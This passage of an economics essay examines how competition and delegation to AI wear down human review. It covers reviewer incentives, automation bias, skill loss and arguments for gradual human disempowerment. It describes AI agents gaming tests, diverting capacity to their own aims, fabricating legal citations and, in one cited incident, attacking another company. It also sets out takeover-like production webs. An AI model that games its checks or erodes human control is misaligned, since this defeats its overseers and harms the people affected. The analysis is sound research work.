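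None of these experiments varied both delegation and rivalry among real people. A simple experiment could do so using the die task with four groups. Participants would either report the rolls themselves or set a goal for a machine that reports them, and would either be paid whatever was reported or earn money only by reporting more than an opponent. If rivalry lowered honesty by the same amount whether or not people delegated, the two problems could have separate remedies. If it lowered honesty much more when a machine reported the rolls, experiments without rivals would understate the danger in competitive markets. A longer experiment could let people see how often each opponent had lied before and choose whom to deal with, since the main thing the die task leaves out is the risk real firms face of losing future business.

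## Does human checking survive competition?

A manager who worries that an AI system makes mistakes or lies can pay someone to check its work. This counts as human review only if the reviewer has the time, skill and authority to reject what the system produces. Alder and Birch dropped human review because it cost money and their customers couldn't see it. Review can also get worse at a firm that wants to keep it, because people have less reason to check an AI system carefully as the system improves.

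### What a careful reviewer costs

Suppose Alder's software proposes a payout for every claim and gets a share p of them wrong. An adjuster who checks a claim properly catches 80% of errors, but the check takes effort that she values at $1. Alder can't see how carefully she checks, so it pays her a bonus for each payout that turns out to be correct.

If she approves a claim unread, it is correct with probability 1 − p. If she checks it, the probability is 1 − 0.2p, because only a fifth of the errors get past her. Checking raises her chance of a bonus by 0.8p, so it is worth her while only if

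bonus ≥ 1/(0.8p).

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | Harm per error that would justify paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | about $150 |
| 1% | $125 | about $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | about $1.6 million |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The bonus grows as errors become rarer because an adjuster who checked nothing would still collect it on nearly every claim. The last column grows faster because Alder pays a larger bonus while fewer checks prevent an error. If Alder could watch the adjuster work, it could pay her $1 a check, and checking would be worthwhile once an error did more than $12.50, $125 or $1,250 of harm, depending on the error rate.

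Fines would be much cheaper than bonuses. At an error rate of 1%, Alder could pay $1.25 a claim and fine the adjuster $125 for each error she missed. At 0.1% it could still pay $1.25, but the fine would have to be $1,250, and few adjusters would accept a job in which one missed error could cost a week's wages. Ordinary employment lies in between, since an adjuster who misses too many errors may lose her job. The paradox is therefore most serious where reviewers have little to lose, as in piecework.

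Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version for reviewers whose pay can't fall below zero. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes can't avoid rising costs either, but their proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, that minimum triples for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, while the minimum under linear pay rises a hundredfold. A more elaborate scheme might therefore cost much less than the table suggests.

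According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position can delay using better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. Competition probably favours relying on the AI alone, because if Alder delays or buys a less reliable system, Birch gets the savings first.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

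Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks where the firm already knows the right one. The reviewer would get a bonus only for correcting a planted error. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

If Alder plants errors in 5% of claims, an adjuster who checks has a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance of earning the bonus on any claim. A $25 bonus is then enough to cover her $1 of effort, and Alder pays an average of $1 a claim, however rare the software's own errors become.

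The adjuster must not be able to recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes that people corrected, since these look natural. Alder would also have to make sure no planted error reached a customer.

They tested the method on existing data from an opinion survey and a protein study, and estimated that it could cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study. No reviewers took part, and the calculation assumed a formula for how people respond to pay, so the savings still need to be tested with real employees.

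Planted errors make it cheaper to keep human checkers attentive, but they don't give a firm a reason to spend the money. When the software errs once in a thousand claims, Alder pays for 1,250 checks to catch one real error. It will do so only if that error would cost Alder itself more than $1,250, but most of the harm may fall on the claimant.

### When doing the work is cheaper than checking it

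Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this problem to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result is limited by people's time and experience. In the core of their model, the two costs are

cost of doing = i/K and cost of verifying = w × t/S.

Here i is the difficulty of the task, K is effective computing power, w is the wage, t is the time it takes to discover a mistake, and S is the checkers' experience. Firms give a task to AI when AI can do it for less than w. They can afford to check the work when verifying it costs less than B, the most they are willing to spend on checking.

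Suppose paying a person to handle a complicated liability claim costs $40, checking the result costs $30, and Alder will spend at most $15 on a check. While the software costs $60 a claim, a person does the work. Once it costs $6, the software does the work, and nobody checks it because a check still costs $30. The work has moved from someone who understood the claim to a system whose output Alder won't pay to verify.

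Catalini and colleagues derive four propositions from equations like these:

- More computing power extends what AI can do cheaply, but people's experience limits what they can check.
- If automation removes the work through which people gain experience, checking becomes more expensive.
- AI systems drift away from what their users want unless people keep correcting them.
- Firms can check a larger share of the work if they have bigger budgets for it, more practice or quicker feedback.

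The model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It also partly assumes its main conclusion, because computing power affects the cost of doing the work but not the cost of verifying it. In some fields AI may reduce both, as when it writes a mathematical proof in a form that a simple program can check. Catalini and colleagues accept that such fields exist and that better monitoring tools would help. They warn that an AI system used to check another may share its blind spots, but they assume the size of that effect rather than measure it.

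The claim that unverified use becomes privately rational comes from a shorter extension, which Catalini and colleagues describe as a sketch. In it, a firm weighs the cost of checking against the share of the harm it would have to pay for. Suppose $10,000 of extra checking would prevent $30,000 of harm. If Alder would bear a fifth of that harm, checking would save it only $6,000, so it doesn't check. If it would bear half, checking would save it $15,000, so it does. Firms also underinvest in checking because some of what it produces, such as better tools and knowledge of common failures, helps their rivals too.

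This reasoning is sound for a firm that escapes most of the harm it causes, but it describes an ordinary externality that isn't specific to AI. The further claim that economies will drift towards high measured output with little real value is a prediction. The model shows how that could happen but contains no estimate of how much work now goes unchecked or how much of that work is wrong.

### Reviewers who stop looking

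A firm that does pay for review may get less than it expects because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right. They did much better than the least experienced when it was wrong, but still gave the correct rating only about 46% of the time.

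Better AI can make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess résumés. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice. Those whose system was right only 75% of the time stayed more alert and got better at using it.

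Accepting a suggestion without checking isn't always a bias. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a perfectly rational person will sometimes follow an AI that is less accurate than she is, because thinking takes effort. In their model she accepts its answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − λ/(γ + β),

where the two P's are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ her reward for a correct answer and β her penalty for a wrong one.

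Suppose an adjuster is right 95% of the time and the software 90%. She would pay $2 to avoid the effort of deciding a claim herself, and she earns $10 if the decision is correct and loses $20 if it is wrong. Since a correct decision leaves her $30 better off than a wrong one, saving $2 of effort makes up for a loss of about 7 percentage points in accuracy. She therefore accepts the software's answer as long as it is right at least 88% of the time. Accepting it earns her $7 on average, compared with $6.50 after effort for deciding herself, although her own decisions are better for her employer and the claimant.

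Holstein and colleagues then tested ways of paying people to think for themselves. They asked 180 participants to identify objects in 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI. One group earned 6p for each correct answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. A second earned 3p, plus 3p for any correct answer they worked out themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for working it out themselves, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus made people follow bad advice less often and improved the joint results. The bonus that applied to every photograph encouraged people to put the extra pay ahead of accuracy, since they could earn it even where the AI was more likely to be right.

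Workers may also put in less effort because they overestimate the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects and put less into each one as the AI improves. If they judge the AI correctly, a better system always improves the joint result, because they use the time saved to complete more projects. But workers who overrate the AI can withdraw so much effort that a better system makes the joint result worse. A firm that tells its staff how often its software fails might therefore gain more than one that buys a better version. The model hasn't been fitted to data, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

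### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need to know the work they check, and people mostly learn it by doing it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, these doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites these figures but notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the drop and that Budzyń and colleagues have issued a correction. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

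Bauer also argues that reliable AI gives people less practice at catching errors. In his model, the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill is

γ/(φπ + γ),

where π is how often the AI fails, γ is how quickly skill fades and φ is how much people learn from a failure. Bauer's figures imply that radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases if the AI fails on 10% of them, and software developers 75% if it fails on 30%. At a failure rate of 1%, with γ and φ equal, the share is 99%. At that point the firm would save almost nothing by using AI.

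The formula makes the strong assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. But a radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer practises on every scan, and a trainee can learn from old cases with known outcomes. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose the formula's values to fit published findings rather than estimating them. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the percentages are too uncertain to use as staffing targets.

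In the model by Catalini and colleagues, losing practice could make review more expensive. Their equations have experience level off at the time people spend on work and training divided by the rate at which experience fades. Suppose adjusters spend 40% of their time settling claims and lose a tenth of their experience each year, so their experience levels off at 0.4/0.1 = 4. If software takes over most of the claims and that time falls to 10%, their experience drops to 1 and each check costs four times as much. Adjusters could prevent this by spending the other 30% on simulated claims, provided they learned as much from those as from real ones. Alder would pay for that training, but Birch could hire the people Alder trained.

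The lower employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is consistent with fewer people learning to do those jobs. But it doesn't show that experienced reviewers have become scarce, and it may take a decade for a shortage of trainees to lead to a shortage of experts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents can wear down the abilities it requires. A supervisor has to follow a long stream of plans, tool use and approval requests, usually while doing her own work. She starts approving requests without reading them and loses track of what the agent is doing, so she is least prepared when she needs to intervene. If developers train later models on these careless approvals, the models could also learn that bad actions are acceptable.

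This position paper reviews existing research, much of it on aviation and older software, and doesn't measure how quickly people get worse at supervising AI agents. Its proposed remedies include pausing at important decisions, rotating reviewers and keeping people in practice. Most of these slow the work down, so a firm under competitive pressure has a reason to skip them even if it agrees with the paper about the problem.

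### Developers, health insurers and lawyers

Human review fails for several reasons, and competition is seldom the documented one. In He and colleagues' (2026) study of 802 software developers, the documented pressure was a management target to double their output. Managers may set such a target because they fear their rivals, but the target alone isn't evidence of that. If developers write twice as much code and their colleagues have no more time to review it, each change gets half the attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped with coding agents by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

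In health insurance, the documented motive is saving money. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between a diagnosis and a treatment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Internal company documents recorded the savings from adding particular tests to the system. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. Whether or not the software counts as AI, 1.2 seconds is too short for a useful human review.

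In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege the company used the software's estimates to override doctors, and that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the software only guides its staff and that doctors make the decisions. In February 2025, a judge let the claims for breach of contract go ahead and dismissed others.

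Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of all decisions were wrong. But according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the insurer would have heard about very few of its errors. Humana, a competitor, faces a similar lawsuit over the same software, but using the same product doesn't show that either copied the other.

Lawyers who file invented citations have mostly been careless. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who used it testified that he had thought it was a kind of search engine. Cost played a small part, since his firm's legal research service gave him limited access to federal cases. The judge imposed the fine largely because the lawyers stood by the citations after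 others had questioned them.

Two larger firms had to pay about $31,000 in 2025 over a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*. One lawyer had used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues, who built it into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The way the lawyers divided the work was at fault, because each could assume that someone else had checked them.

Looking up a citation takes minutes and a false one can damage a career, so the effort of checking doesn't explain these failures. The *Mata* case also shows that rivalry can lead to checking. The airline's lawyers tried to find the cited decisions, couldn't, and told the court. They had a reason to check because a mistake by the other side helped their client. A claimant who receives a low offer from an insurer seldom has someone to check it on his behalf.

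### When the AI does better alone

Some human review should disappear, because reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. As AI improves, a reviewer who doesn't improve with it can start to add more errors than she removes. Suppose Alder's software errs on 2% of claims, and an adjuster catches 80% of those errors but wrongly changes 3% of the correct payouts. Her review leaves the software's errors in 0.4% of claims and adds new ones to about 2.9%, raising the total from 2% to 3.3%. If the software had erred on 10% of claims, the same habits would have cut the errors by about half.

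Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others of hundreds of professional radiologists. Those with an AI tool did about as well as those without one, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Those with the tool changed their assessments in response to it, but gave it too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its assessment as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same scan.

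Moehring's result is compatible with the mammogram experiment, in which readers trusted the AI too much, because the same person can accept an AI's wrong suggestions and also ignore correct ones that would have fixed her own mistakes. The mammogram figures show what happened when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while Moehring's result is an average over all cases, most of which the AI got right.

Firms can often do better by dividing cases between people and AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing once the AI handled the confident cases.

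Dividing the cases also reduces what it costs to keep an adjuster attentive. Suppose Alder's software is confident about 90% of claims and wrong on 0.5% of those, but wrong on 15% of the rest. Its overall error rate is just under 2%, so an adjuster who checked everything would need a bonus of about $64 for each correct claim. If she checks only the uncertain claims, $8.33 is enough, and those claims contain about three-quarters of the errors. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and it leaves the errors the software makes confidently unchecked.

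### Customers who pay for checked work

Competition can support human review, just as it can support honesty, when customers want it and can tell whether they are getting it. Klarna, a payments company, publicised a chatbot that it said did the work of hundreds of customer service agents, and later brought back human agents. Qi and Wang cite the company's explanation that it still had to combine speed with human empathy and good service. Customers notice bad service at once, so a firm that cuts too much can find out quickly, but they take much longer to notice that nobody read a claim they filed.

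A company can use a guarantee to show customers that it reviews its work, even if they can't see the review. Suppose the software at both insurers gets 2% of claims wrong, but Alder's adjusters reduce this to 0.4%. Each insurer considers paying $5,000 to any customer whose claim it settles wrongly, and customers can prove half of the errors. The guarantee would cost Alder an average of $10 a claim and Birch $50. If customers would pay $30 more per claim for it, Alder gains by offering it as long as its review costs less than $20 a claim. Birch would lose money by copying it, so customers can infer from the guarantee that Alder checks its work.

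Bauer studies when contract law permits such promises. Customers who can prove only half the errors must be promised twice their loss to be fully compensated on average, but courts in some countries refuse to enforce agreed damages that look like a penalty. Of the ten combinations of occupation and market he examined in Britain and the United States, only British software development and British auditing met his full condition. Where the condition isn't met, a firm can make errors easier to prove, for example by keeping detailed records of what its software did and who approved it.

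Professional services may move in this direction. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) points out that the formula of consultants times hours times hourly rates describes less and less of what consulting firms charge for. At first, clients may know even less about how much human work went into a report. If AI later makes results easier to measure, clients could pay for those results, and the firm would bear more of the cost of its mistakes. That would give it a reason to check its work, but mainly for mistakes that show up before the final payment.

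## Could repeated delegation cost people control of the economy?

Alder can rehire its adjusters if it regrets dismissing them. Bringing people back would be harder in an economy where most firms and public offices had stopped relying on them, because people might lack the money, skills or political influence to insist on a reversal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many small handovers to AI, each sensible at the time, could lead to such an economy.

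### The argument in six steps

1. Companies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people choose what to buy and whom to vote for, and partly because both depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI reduces that dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones, but AI may be able to do the harder ones too.
3. Competition penalises those who hold back. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals.
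4. People lose influence as they become less necessary. A strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' work, and a government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that let them automate further.
6. Eventually people may not control enough resources to change course.

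Firms and governments, following their own incentives, could leave people with less and less influence even if no AI sought power and each system did what its owner asked.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and rapid economic growth hides the change. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

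The paper relies on reasoning and historical comparisons, and has no data on AI causing such a loss. Its best evidence for step 4 comes from states that get most of their income from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil.

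### Automated firms and selfish software

Andrew Critch described a similar process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his stories, humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues in much the same way no matter who carries out each part. For example, if one manager refuses to automate, a competitor automates instead.

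Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch and Stuart Russell's later version of the idea, in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster too. An AI-run mine might sell metal to an AI-run robot factory that sells robots back to the mine. Once enough companies trade this way, they form a "production web" that doesn't need human workers or customers, and so has no commercial reason to protect people.

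But the mine and the factory presumably have shareholders, who would want dividends to spend on food and houses. The web becomes dangerous only if the owners lose control of it or don't care what it does to everyone else. Critch has put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%, but this is a personal judgement.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition also determines which kinds of AI spread. Lecture slides of the same name (Hendrycks, 2024) give the argument in three steps: evolution produces selfish behaviour, natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies.

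Suppose insurers whose software underpays claimants have 10% of the market, and their lower costs let them grow 20% a year faster than the rest. After 12 years they would have about half the market, even if nobody intended underpayment to become common. If fines removed their cost advantage, their share would stay at 10%.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023) that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model. The insurance example shows why a model matters, since the result depends entirely on the size of the advantage and whether anyone acts to remove it.

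Philosophers raise a different objection in *The Selfish Machine*, that people choose which AI systems to keep and can favour obedient, unaggressive ones, as breeders did with domestic animals. This objection is good where a bad choice harms the buyer. But breeders also produced guard dogs, which obey their owners and bite other people. In the die-rolling experiments, participants who could choose an agent preferred dishonest ones, so human choice can also favour software that harms others. The philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

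### Who gets the money when AI does the work

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own the companies.

Suppose Alder pays $60 million a year in wages and $40 million to shareholders. If AI did all the work at almost no cost and premiums stayed the same, the shareholders would receive nearly $100 million. The money would still go to people, though no longer to employees. Competition may force Alder to let AI run the business, but not to let AI own it. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become highly concentrated among a small number of people, rather than everyone losing control.

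AI systems might also earn and save money of their own. Davidson replies that they are easy to copy, so competition between them could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax whatever they earned. Another commenter on his post objected that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs and build lasting advantages.

Kulveit answered in the same discussion that it is hard to own a share of everything while the economy is changing quickly, because most of the gains may go to new companies. In the paper, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, though they started out rich. Owners also need the state to protect their property, and everyone else would need it to tax AI and share out the money. People would thus become more dependent on a state that needed them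 less than before. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf added that a person who loses their savings can earn more money if they can work, but may starve if they have no prospect of wages.

Kulveit also pointed out that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. Another participant replied that English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, so their history is poor evidence for a quiet loss of control.

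These answers show that ownership would be fragile protection for most people and no protection for those who own nothing, but they don't show that every owner would lose control. Davidson's forecast of concentrated wealth therefore seems more likely than the paper's worst case, although a family living on wages might find little difference between the two.

### Whether customers and voters can still steer

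As long as people hold the money, firms have to make things that people will buy. Kulveit replied to Davidson that AI could increasingly shape what people want, because it would produce much of what they read and watch. Davidson answered that people would own that AI too. But the owner of a clickbait company profits from clicks even if the clickbait harms its readers. Customers also can't reward firms for practices they can't see, which is why Alder and Birch could drop human review without losing business.

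Votes may be stronger protection than purchases. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote, which is evidence against step 4. However, pensioners live among younger people, many of them their children, who pay the taxes and staff the police, and there has not yet been a democracy that needed almost none of its voters' work.

Cowen doubts that people were ever in control. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment*, he observes that, with or without AI, an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that such unity is rare because other people don't collude well enough. He expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, and sees no reason why Chinese and American systems would collude against people.

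This is a good argument against a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues don't predict one. An insurance adjuster is out of work if no insurer needs their skills, even if the insurers compete fiercely with each other. Cowen's point about ownership is more useful, because wealth would be less likely to concentrate in the way Davidson expects if many people owned AI.

### Handing decisions to AI that serves people well

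Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a loss of control. If an AI system reliably did what people wanted, they might control events better by letting it decide. A minister who has time to read only ten pages of a thousand-page budget controls very little of it. An AI that checked every line against her aims could give her more influence over the result, even if she approved none of the lines herself.

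Kulveit responded in the discussion by asking whom such an AI would serve. If a government's AI served the institution, the people in charge might come to only approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. The same question applies to Alder, where claims software could do exactly what its owner wanted and still underpay customers.

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as good AI. Kulveit thinks people could gradually lose influence even if AI did what its developers wanted and resolved conflicts between them tolerably well. He accepts that the argument would fail if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson would worry much less even if AI met only the first standard, because citizens could have AI systems to represent their interests.

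One of the paper's co-authors gave a stronger reply, that competition might stop people from using trustworthy AI even if it existed. Suppose a system that treats claimants fairly costs Alder 5% more than one that doesn't. The technical problem is solved, but Alder may buy the cheaper system because it fears that Birch will. Better technology would help by reducing the 5% difference, and so would a rule that applied to both insurers.

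Davidson guesses that everyone losing control, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what they intend. He calls his notes "very rough", and he is comparing only how likely these dangers are relative to each other.

### Waiting until the problems appear

If the loss of control is gradual, people may have time to notice and respond. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work until then, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help. He also thinks a few powerful countries and companies could coordinate, because they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish a rival that broke an agreement.

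The paper's co-author doubted that leaders would coordinate. Some might agree to let their AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for being rich until then. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might disagree about how to divide the gains.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. People come to prefer AI that flatters them, so fewer of them hear warnings. The blocs can't check each other's AI because inspections might reveal their secrets. To stay competitive, people use systems that return a tiny part of the value to them and use the rest for worthless goals. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

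Waiting is reasonable only if people can still reverse the delegation later. A sudden accident gives a clear warning, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and OpenAI paused some of its training. The slow loss of skilled people may give no such warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Alder could then have nobody to rehire, even if AI never became as good as people had expected. It may be worth paying to maintain some skills before anyone knows whether the rest of the argument is right.

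### When an AI agent has its own aims

In the first example, Alder's shareholders kept the profits because the AI worked for them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models what happens when AI agents also have aims their owners don't share. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views are Pinter's own.

Each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity. Its agent uses an amount a for the firm's work and diverts an amount b to something else. At Alder, the agent might spend computing power on scoring well in a test of its claims handling without handling claims any better. The owner knows that the agent wants a high score but can't directly control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

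mΠ + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π is the firm's profit, and m is the average share of income that remains after losses affecting the whole economy. ψ is the weight the agent gives to its score, and b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops being worthwhile. The agent diverts capacity until another unit is worth the same in either use:

mγY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Y is output and γ measures how strongly output responds to useful AI. The left side is what one more unit of useful capacity adds to profit, after losses, and the right side is what one more unit of diversion adds to the agent's score.

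Prices discourage the agent from diverting capacity because useful AI becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. With γ at 0.2, as in Pinter's main illustration, output falls by 13% if every agent diverts half its capacity. Firms then want fewer workers, so wages fall. Because labour is cheaper and useful AI is scarcer, one more unit of useful AI adds 74% more to profit than it did before the diversion. The agent also cares about profit, so it has more reason to return to the firm's work. This happens even if owners don't notice the diversion, though workers bear part of the loss through lower wages.

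### How the same economy can end up well or badly

Diversion can also harm other firms, for instance if agents interfere with computer systems that many companies share. In the model, the probability of a loss that hits everyone is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous it is. If the loss happens, people keep only a share ρ of their income, so m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q.

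The common loss destroys profits but does not affect the agent's test score. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less valuable to the agent relative to a high score, so the agent diverts more from that work to raising its score. Prices then do less to limit diversion. The extra incentive to divert would disappear if the loss reduced the value of the score in the same proportion as profits.

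Agents' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. Each does mostly useful work if it expects the others to divert little, because it then expects profits to survive. If each expects the others to divert a lot, it sees little point in earning profits that will probably vanish. The table applies Pinter's formulas to his example, with output set at 100 when nobody diverts anything.

| | Good equilibrium | Bad equilibrium |
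|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any loss | 99 | 66 |
| Average income after losses | 86 | 1.5 |

The technology and the agents' aims are the same in both columns. There is a third equilibrium at about 35% diversion, but small errors in agents' expectations would push them away from it. The example is deliberately extreme, since a common loss destroys 99% of income. With milder losses or less dangerous diversion, there may be only one equilibrium.

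The model partly supports both sides. Owners' profits do influence what the agents do, as Davidson would expect, but they don't ensure that agents act in everyone's interest. The problem also depends on agents having goals their owners don't share, so the model doesn't show that people would lose control of AI that did as they asked. The model assumes that people own every firm and receive all the income, so it leaves out the political half of Kulveit's argument.

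One extension of the model shows that controlling AI and protecting workers are separate problems. Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%, while keeping AI capacity fixed. Output rises by about 5% and diversion by the agents falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful AI work is more rewarding, but wages fall by about 11%.

Another extension addresses Cowen's hope that many separate AI systems would keep each other in check. A single controller directing the agents of many firms has more reason to limit diversion, because its own clients would suffer from the risk of a common loss, but also more reason to increase it, because diversion keeps their wage bills down. Having more independent controllers therefore isn't always safer.

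### Charges on capacity and spending on checks

In the basic model, firms install too much AI because each treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed, although their combined investment raises both. In one of Pinter's examples, people would be best off if firms installed 14% less capacity than they choose. A charge on capacity could reduce investment, much as the automation tax did in the layoff trap, but its purpose here is to reduce diversion.

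Charging the wrong industry could make things worse. Suppose software firms' agents divert 61% of their capacity and device makers' agents divert 0.25%. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. In this example, a charge on device makers makes people worse off, while a charge on software firms makes them better off. An equal charge on both industries helps, and a small equal charge also helped in all 27 variations Pinter tried. But the benefit can be tiny. In the main example, an equal charge of a tenth of the usual cost of adding capacity was worth as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption.

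Spending more on verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to game, doesn't always help either. Each owner assumes wages will stay the same when deciding how much to spend. But if every firm adds tests, agents do more useful work, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less than the owners expected, and agents resume some of their diversion. Total diversion still falls, but the improvement may be worth less than the tests cost.

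Firms in the model would spend slightly too much on verification if there were no common losses. When common losses are possible, better tests also make everyone safer, so firms may spend too much or too little. Catalini and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about verification, but they took wages as given. In Pinter's model, firms do better if they move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a common loss fall.

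The model's estimates of size are weak evidence, because Pinter got the key numbers by asking four language models to each assess an imagined group of 10,000 software firms three times. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that only one equilibrium exists. The low diversion is mostly an assumption in the language models' answers, not a result. Two of the 36 further scenarios they supplied implied loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests measuring real agents instead.

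### Observations that would count for or against

In a simplified model in Kulveit's paper, wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything, so rising wages would not refute the argument. This makes the argument hard to test early, which is a weakness. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would support step 2, since that share has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century, but it wouldn't establish step 4 unless people also lost influence over firms and governments.

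Gartner expects many firms to take decisions back from AI, and their results could be used to test step 3. If these firms lose customers to similar firms that still leave such decisions to AI, competition does penalise restraint. If they do just as well, the pressure is weaker than step 3 assumes. The comparison has to account for why each firm pulled back, because a firm whose AI agent had just made an expensive mistake might have lost customers anyway.

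To test step 4, researchers could track places where AI companies come to pay most of the taxes. Worse schools or weaker voting rights would support the argument, particularly if they came after the change in tax revenue. If voters there kept their rights and won a share of the new income, that would count against it. Figures on who owns AI companies would help show whether the gains were reaching ordinary households or only a small elite.

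A production web would reduce the share of output that goes to consumers, which is now about 70% in the United States. A few years of decline might mean only that companies were building data centres to serve consumers later. Critch's scenario would be much more plausible if the share kept falling after the building boom ended and AI-run firms were mostly supplying each other.

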